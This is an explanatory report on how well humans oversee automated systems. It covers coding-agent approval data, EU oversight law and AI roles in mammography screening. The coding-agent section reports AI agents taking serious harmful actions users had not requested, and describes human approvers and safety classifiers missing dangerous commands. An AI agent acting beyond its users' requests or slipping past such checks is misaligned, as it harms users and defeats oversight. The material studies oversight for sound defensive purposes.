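People who leave most decisions to a machine may be less able to take over from it. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if the machine did more of a given function or also performed a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

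The results are in Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. A higher degree of automation went with better performance while the machine was working (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). They also understood the situation less well (−0.29). Researchers sometimes call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees have farther to fall.

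The harm seemed most likely once automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. This is the step from analyst to advisor, before the machine has any power to act. A hospital that already uses a program as an advisor may therefore have accepted some of this harm, and the meta-analysis doesn't show how much more harm letting the program decide would cause.

The evidence that performance falls after a breakdown is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The fall was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.031), which checks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.06. Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection of the 18 studies reasonable but doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

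A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong decision. A pilot knows when the autopilot has switched off, but a program that misses a tumour on a scan looks the same as one that is working well. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence of how well people take over a task than of how well they notice the machine's mistakes.

### How people approve the actions of AI agents

Coding tools give much more direct evidence about spotting mistakes. An *AI agent* is an AI system that can act through tools, such as by running commands or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each action by default. Its usage records show how people respond when those requests arrive all day.

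Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run commands but rejected 39% of its plans. The approval rate has the same weakness as an agreement fraction, because most commands are harmless and a careful overseer would approve them too. The rejected plans suggest that users were willing to say no. A plan covers the whole task and arrives before the work starts, while a request to run one more command interrupts work that already seems to be going well.

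To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. During each tester's session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks any it considers dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point.

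Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product needs less supervision. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might catch more. Still, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when fatigue can't have been the main problem.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions manually, 6.3% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

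Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The number of approval requests is part of the problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 720 would have needed a person's approval in manual mode.

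Many users respond by giving up approval altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

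Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that people were catching dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve nothing in advance also have more opportunities to interrupt, because the agent no longer stops to ask them. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

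The agent can also hand control back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This resembles the delegation that worked in Fügener and colleagues' study, but the records don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

Human oversight was less common on harder tasks. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person in some way, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Another Claude model classified the actions but could not see everything that happened outside the agent, so a person may have checked some of the work later.

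### What the law requires

European law requires human oversight of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions that rely on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

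Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee approve each decision as a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act classes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

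These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 requires more than a person who can intervene, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Overseers who have clear information, a warning about automation bias and a way to stop the system might still approve nearly all of its decisions.

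*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring people to oversee an algorithm creates a false sense of security if they can't reliably correct it. An agency can then adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm and avoid accountability by pointing to the human overseer when someone objects. The overseer may also feel responsible, or be blamed, for errors they had little chance of catching.

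The argument depends on how well overseers perform, which can differ between systems. People who approve 97% of commands but reject 39% of plans are not equally ineffective at both. But the argument is right to require evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. A hospital should first decide whether the program's errors would be acceptable if nobody were watching. If they wouldn't be, it should insert films with known errors into the normal workflow, count how many the radiologists stop, and rely on oversight only to the extent that they catch them.

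## Concurrent reader, second reader and triage in medical imaging

Breast cancer screening has provided some of the largest tests of these roles in ordinary practice. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If they disagree, the case goes to a third radiologist or a meeting for a decision, a step called *arbitration*. The clinic then *recalls* women for further tests if their mammograms still look suspicious. In Germany, radiologists find cancer in about six of every 1,000 women screened, so they spend most of their time on normal mammograms. Hospitals hope AI can take over some of that work without missing more cancers.

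### One mammogram in five roles

Suppose a mammogram shows a small, faint tumour that a radiologist would overlook but a program rates as highly suspicious.

If the program is a *concurrent reader*, its marks are on the screen when the radiologist opens the mammogram. The radiologist sees a circle around the tumour and decides what it is. If the program is a *second reader*, the radiologist reads the mammogram unaided before turning on the marks. A radiologist who had judged the mammogram normal can then reconsider. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, define the two roles this way and report that developers had tested most commercial programs for one or the other.

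A *safety net* is a second reader that usually displays nothing. It alerts the radiologist only when they have called a mammogram normal but the program rates it as highly suspicious.

As an *independent reader*, the program replaces one of the two radiologists. The other radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing the program's answer. If the radiologist concludes "normal" and the program's answer differs, the mammogram goes to arbitration. Researchers often call this "AI as second reader", but they also use that term for a second look by the same radiologist, so a hospital should ask a supplier which one it means.

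In *triage*, the program scores the mammogram before anyone opens it, and the score determines how many radiologists read it. This mammogram scored high, so two radiologists read it. In some designs, nobody reads the mammograms with the lowest scores.

The table shows how the same mammogram would fare if the program missed the tumour.

| Reading role | General role | What the radiologist sees | If the program misses the tumour |
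|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reader | Advisor, AI-first | Marks from the start | The radiologist may search less carefully because there is no mark |
| Second reader | Reviewer | Marks after an unaided reading | The radiologist's own reading stands |
| Safety net | Reviewer | An alert after some "normal" readings | No alert appears, and the radiologist's reading stands |
| Independent reader | Independent second judge | Nothing from the program | Only one radiologist is left to find it |
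| Triage | Decision-maker for mammograms that nobody reads | Sometimes the score or marks | One radiologist reads it, or none |

### Computer-aided detection

The early programs for marking suspicious areas were called *computer-aided detection*, or CAD. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets. It was approved as a second reader, so radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram themselves before checking the marks. Within three years, 10% of US mammography facilities had adopted it.

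The results in practice were disappointing. Seven of 43 facilities in three US states adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. After adopting it, they recalled women after 132 of every 1,000 mammograms, up from 101, and performed about 20% more biopsies. Yet they found almost the same number of cancers, 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 4.15 before.

After CAD was introduced, *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whose mammograms radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers they flagged, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. With sensitivity as the hit rate and the share of women without cancer who were recalled as the false alarm rate, d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after, while c fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling which of them had cancer.

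Only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, so a modest gain in sensitivity remains possible. But CAD was also associated with lower overall accuracy in a comparison across all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences among patients and among radiologists.

CAD has done better on lung scans. As a second reader, it significantly improves nodule detection compared with a radiologist alone, according to Gleeson and colleagues. But few departments have adopted it. Experienced radiologists already find most nodules, and they consider CAD a "time-thief" because they have to sort through its false marks.

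### Reading time and sensitivity

Using AI as a second reader adds work after a complete unaided reading, while using it as a concurrent reader may let the radiologist finish sooner. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, reviewed 48 studies from clinical settings. The table shows average reading times from seven of them.

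| Images | When the AI's marks appeared | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional mammograms | From the start | 64 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Chest CT | From the start | 7 min 1 s | 5 min 28 s |
| X-rays | From the start | 67 seconds | 57 seconds (not significant) |
| Chest CT | After an unaided reading | 4 min 30 s | 3 min 43 s |
| Chest CT | After an unaided reading | 4 min 56 s | 5 min 29 s |
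| Mammograms | After an unaided reading | 118 seconds | 141 seconds |
| Chest CT | After an unaided reading | 75 seconds | 97 seconds |

An extra 23 seconds per mammogram adds up to about 38 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100. Only one system used as a second reader seemed to save time, which is hard to explain unless radiologists shortened their own reading because they knew the system's marks would follow.

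These figures are rough. Wenderott and colleagues rated 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies at serious or critical risk of bias, and their three meta-analyses, covering 12 studies, found no significant effect on time. None of the seven rows compares the two roles using the same images and readers.

Some chest CT studies do make that comparison. Gleeson and colleagues report that concurrent reading was faster in several of them and only slightly less accurate, though they call the evidence limited and mixed. Radiologists may search less thoroughly once they have seen the marks, which would explain a small loss of accuracy. A department under time pressure might accept that loss, but a lung cancer screening programme might not, because its purpose is to find nodules.

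Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found only two studies of concurrent reading of mammograms that met their criteria. Both compared results before and after a clinic introduced AI. Cancers found per 1,000 women rose from 5.8 to 9.0 in Spain and from 5.9 to 7.3 in the United States. The combined estimate is a 31% increase, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 10% decrease to a 91% increase.

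In the Spanish programme, both radiologists saw the same marks, so they were more likely to make the same errors. If a missing mark leads both to overlook the same tumour, the second reading doesn't help that patient.

### What wrong suggestions do to readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far radiologists would follow a program that was wrong. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from "negative" to "highly suggestive of cancer". Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of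 experience.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion.

The drop is larger than the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. Readers without any suggestion might have scored below 80%. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step. A product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms might also soon lose its users' trust.

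In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with its false marks. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had three readers, so this is only modest evidence that long experience protects people from false marks.

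Failing to mark a cancer can do as much harm as marking a false one. When AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram with cancer was normal, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that they searched less and were not only anchoring on the AI's suggestion.

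People may read an image correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which radiology trainees received wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the right BI-RADS category, they followed the AI by changing their recommendation for the patient. They chose a wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that tests its radiologists with wrong AI answers should therefore record what they recommend as well as how they read the image.

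### MASAI's results

The largest randomised trial described here, Sweden's MASAI, combined triage with concurrent reading. A program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the program's marks on images with scores of 8 to 10. The rule was to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

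*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomised in 2021 and 2022.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers tested whether AI-supported screening was *non-inferior* to screening without AI, meaning that its interval cancer rate was higher by no more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported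 screening was non-inferior because even the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was within the margin.

The same confidence interval also includes no difference, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" and reports a 12% reduction, from 93 interval cancers to 82. The counts are correct, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

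The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it isn't direct evidence of fewer interval cancers. In screening, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 76 extra cancers would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, accounting for most of the gain. Finding them earlier may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

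AI-supported screening also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University. Even without the claim in the headline, this is a strong result for a hospital short of radiologists, because specificity did not fall and interval cancers did not rise substantially.

It is less clear which role produced the extra detections. The marks may have raised detection by 36% while the loss of a second radiologist lowered it by 5%. Or the marks may have raised it by 10%, and knowing which mammograms were high-risk may have raised it by another 17%. Either combination would give the observed 29% increase. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed four groups: triage only, marks only, both and neither.

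A hospital that buys only one of the two functions therefore can't assume that it will find more cancers. The saving in work is easier to attribute to triage. If about a tenth of mammograms receive a score of 10, triage requires 110 readings per 100 mammograms instead of 200. This is 45% fewer, almost exactly the saving in the trial.

### Testing the roles separately

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 arrangements using the same 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. In this study, called GEMINI, radiologists read every mammogram in the usual way without seeing the AI's results. If they decided against recall but the program recommended it, two or three senior radiologists looked again, with the suspicious regions outlined. This extra review was live, and the researchers simulated most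 of the other arrangements.

The program sent the mammograms of 1,345 women (12.4%) to the extra review. The senior radiologists recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Used alone, the review increased recalls by 11.3% and readings by 6%.

The researchers simulated using the program in place of the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recall. At one cut-off, this would have reduced readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any cancer that routine reading had found. Combining this substitution with the live review would have found 10.4% more cancers and left recalls almost unchanged. It would also have reduced readings by 31% if one radiologist conducted each extra review, or by 19% if three did.

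In GEMINI, unlike in MASAI, each benefit can therefore be traced to a separate role. The extra cancers were found in the review after routine reading, and the savings came from the program replacing a radiologist. The evidence for the savings is weaker, because radiologists might read differently if they know that no colleague will check most of their "normal" readings. The program also excluded about 10% of mammograms as unsuitable, so the gains would be smaller across everyone screened.

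The 11 extra cancers also show that simulations using old mammograms can underestimate how many cancers a program would help to find. If the program marks a tumour that both radiologists missed, the simulation counts the mark as a false alarm unless the cancer appeared during follow-up, because nobody recalled the woman at the time.

*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used 249,402 old mammograms from Denmark to simulate replacing the first radiologist, the second, or both with an AI program. When the program replaced both, it cleared low-risk mammograms and recalled high-risk women by itself, while two radiologists still read the half in between.

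| Simulated change | Sensitivity | Mammograms sent to arbitration | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the first radiologist | No significant difference | +0.99 points | −48.8% |
| AI replaces the second radiologist | −1.58 points | +1.22 points | −48.7% |
| AI triage replaces both for low- and high-risk mammograms | +1.33 points | −0.88 points | −49.7% |

The program and its cut-off were the same in the first two rows. The results differed because the second radiologists were more experienced and accurate, so replacing them reduced accuracy more. A hospital that pairs a junior with a senior radiologist should therefore be careful about which one it replaces.

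Triage performed best, but the researchers chose its cut-offs using the same mammograms they tested it on, which can overstate a program's accuracy. This version of triage also gave the program much more authority than the one in MASAI, where at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Danish guidelines did not allow a program to replace both readers.

### Comparing the roles across studies

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies covering about a million screenings. The figures below compare AI-supported reading with conventional reading, so 1.00 means no difference.

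| Role | Cancers found (95% interval) | Recalls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Independent reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Concurrent reader | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

They conclude that triage reliably reduces work and recalls, whereas replacing a radiologist may simply move the work to arbitration. The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because nine of the 13 studies were simulations on old mammograms and the roles were tested with different AI programs in different countries. Researchers had also set the triage cut-offs to preserve each screening programme's sensitivity, so the finding that triage detected as many cancers is partly a result of the design. The table counts MASAI as triage, even though its radiologists also saw the AI's marks.

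The results for independent readers depend heavily on what happens after a disagreement. In one German simulation, every woman flagged by either the program or the radiologist was recalled, which raised the recall rate from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women, radiologists discussed any disagreements. The program and one radiologist found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did (4.70 versus 4.50 per 1,000 women), with slightly fewer recalls and 21% fewer arbitrations.

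In an Australian simulation, arbitration roughly quadrupled, from about 5% of mammograms to 20%, but this would offset only part of the reduction in readings. With one arbitrator, 100 mammograms would take about 120 readings instead of 205, a reduction of 41%. If three people attended every arbitration, the reduction would be about 26%. The remaining work may still be hard to staff, because arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading and often needs the most experienced radiologists.

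### A safety net in German screening

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. The program tagged the 57% of mammograms it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists still read these mammograms. As a safety net, the program showed an alert and suggested a location if a radiologist had called one of the most suspicious mammograms normal.

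Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used it. Adjusted for which radiologists read each mammogram and how the program had rated it, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

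The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Before it, 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, while recalls were clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. Some adjustment was necessary because radiologists used the AI viewer more often for mammograms that the program had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues also checked for bias with a "placebo" intervention and found almost none remaining, although the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%. The increase in detection is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial of the same size would provide.

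The safety-net alert appeared on 2,233 mammograms in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of these women would have been diagnosed anyway, because another radiologist also read each mammogram. Still, about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 122 of the mammograms that GEMINI's program sent for extra review. One reason is that GEMINI's program flagged over 12% of mammograms, while the German alert appeared on less than 1%. Another is that two radiologists had already read the mammograms in GEMINI, so a hospital can't judge a program's alerts without knowing how many readings came before them.

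Sossavi and colleagues cite PRAIM as showing that AI reduced reading time by 43%. But in PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues measured time only in the AI group, where radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Normal mammograms might well take less time to read even without the tag, so this difference doesn't show how much time the AI saved.

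### Errors that each role leaves uncaught

With a concurrent reader, the errors most likely to get through are missed tumours that the program doesn't mark and the radiologist would have found alone. A hospital can't detect these errors by counting how often radiologists reject marks, because there was no mark to reject. It could instead have radiologists read mammograms with and without the program, using a set with known cancers, some of which the program missed.

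A second reader or safety net lets the radiologist read the images unaided first, but it cannot catch a cancer that both the radiologist and the program miss. Radiologists can also reject a correct alert, as specialists who have already reached a conclusion often do. In PRAIM they rejected more than half of the alerts, and any cancers among these might be found only after the woman had been given a normal result. A second look can still correct mistakes of judgment as well as oversights. Four of the 11 extra cancers found in GEMINI were in women whose mammograms had already been through arbitration without leading to recall.

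GEMINI's senior radiologists also had to catch the program's false alarms. Of the mammograms they dismissed, 54% were dismissed because they showed no notable change from earlier ones. A reviewer without those earlier images would have had less reason to reject the program's suggestion.

As in a confirmation tree, when the program serves as an independent reader, cancers still go undetected if it and the remaining radiologist both miss them, or if the arbitrators wrongly dismiss them.

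Triage can miss cancers if nobody reads the mammograms that the AI scores lowest. Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, found that a program gave its lowest score to five of 105 cancers in a Turkish screening programme. Triage would have cleared all five women, but radiologists had also missed four of these cancers when they originally read the mammograms.

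PRAIM gives a larger estimate of what radiologists add on these mammograms. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal in the AI group, or 13 per 100,000. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

Radiologists in the control group, who could not see the tag, found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the program had rated as normal, or 23 per 100,000. Seeing the "normal" tag beforehand may have made radiologists in the AI group less likely to find the cancers that the program had missed. The numbers are small enough for chance to be a reasonable explanation, and the AI group recalled slightly more women from these mammograms than the control group did. But the possibility matters for any hospital that relies on a person to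 catch the program's misses. The hospital could test for it by hiding the tag on a random sample and comparing how many cancers radiologists find with and without it.

Cancers missed at screening are found only through follow-up. Of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, only seven linked normal screening results to a cancer registry. A hospital that introduces any of these roles should make that link, and record the program's score and each radiologist's reading for every interval cancer. It could then tell whether the program had missed the tumour, a radiologist had rejected a correct mark, or triage had assigned the mammogram to too few radiologists.

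## Responsibility, vigilance and what people are told

When a screening programme traces a cancer back to a mammogram it had cleared, responsibility may lie with the radiologist who signed the report, the supplier that built the AI, or the hospital that decided how the two would work together. Experiments only partly support the assumption, made in many designs, that naming a human decision-maker will keep that person alert because people are careful about results they are responsible for.

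### Four things that can change separately

*Formal responsibility* is the duty to answer for a decision under a law, contract or hospital rule. *Felt responsibility* is a person's own sense that the outcome depends on them. *Blame* is what other people assign after something goes wrong. *Vigilance* is what a person does to find errors. Researchers measure it by how often people check other evidence, how long they look and how many faults they miss.

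A new role for the AI can change any one of these without changing the others, as these invented examples show.

| What changes | How to measure it | Example in which the rest stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Formal responsibility | Read the rules | The hospital starts requiring a radiologist's signature on reports the program drafts, but the radiologists read no more carefully |
| Felt responsibility | Ask the person, ideally before they know the outcome | The program starts explaining its marks, and the radiologist comes to see the decision as shared |
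| Blame | Ask people who have read about the case | A lawyer discovers that the program had marked a tumour the radiologist dismissed |
| Vigilance | Count checks and missed faults, and time how long people look | After months without a mistake by the program, the radiologist overlooks faint shadows but still feels fully responsible |

Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could erode accountability by weakening their users' sense of moral agency. A rule that names the radiologist as the decision-maker would not necessarily make the radiologist feel responsible.

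### Accountability in simulated cockpits

Psychologists working with NASA studied these questions in the 1990s, using simple automated aids. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

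Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. They underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Although the aid made them less vigilant, they responded correctly to more events overall than the students without it (88.7 compared with 83.7).

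The same researchers then tested whether people would check an aid more if they expected to answer for how they used it. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for probably matters, since a radiologist who has to justify only slow reports has a reason to check less.

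Accountability may help most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability eliminated this difference.

In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, published in 1998, making professional pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more. The researchers made this second comparison after the experiment, and it does not show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may do both. If the feeling does cause checking, a hospital that wants its radiologists to check an AI more would have to make them feel more responsible,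 and adding a line to their job description might not do that.

Accountability can also affect behavior other than checking. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more resources.

### Looking without seeing

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) tested for it with 42 students in Berlin who inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot called Panda had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot only simulated the inspection, and the researchers had chosen the marks.

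Students used the mouse to move a small clear square over each blurred image, which let the researchers record how much of the board each student uncovered and for how long. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the experiment, but only 19 of 24 in the last quarter.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working with the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups had uncovered about the same area in the first three quarters of the experiment and spent about the same time on each board. They also gave similar answers when asked whether they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it uncovered. The researchers cite similar findings among pilots, who looked at a display showing that the autopilot was in the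 wrong mode but did not notice the error.

A hospital that relies on reading times or eye tracking could therefore miss a decline in vigilance that a test containing known faults would reveal.

The evidence for this decline is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.06. The groups also differed in more than teamwork. Those with the robot had seen it mark 72 defects in a row without a miss, and its 19 correct marks in the last quarter may have distracted them from the five unmarked defects. To isolate the effect of teamwork, researchers could show everyone the same marks and tell only half that a robot partner had made them.

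As in Skitka's experiment, the help improved detection more than the loss of vigilance reduced it. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so students who left its marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five would have caught about 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone.

Conversely, people can report less effort without performing worse. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which people packed gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. Participants tended to report the least effort with the robot, but they packed just as well. *Idle Minds* reports that the effect of AI on social loafing varied, so a hospital should not assume that people will slack off whenever they work with an AI.

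### Reminders at the moment of disagreement

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) is the most direct test of formal responsibility. In an online experiment in China between December 2025 and January 2026, 96 licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam. After each diagnosis they rated their confidence, then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

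Before starting, physicians read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. One group was told that clinicians had full responsibility, and another that the two sides shared it equally. A third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received no such intervention.

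| Group (24 physicians each) | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

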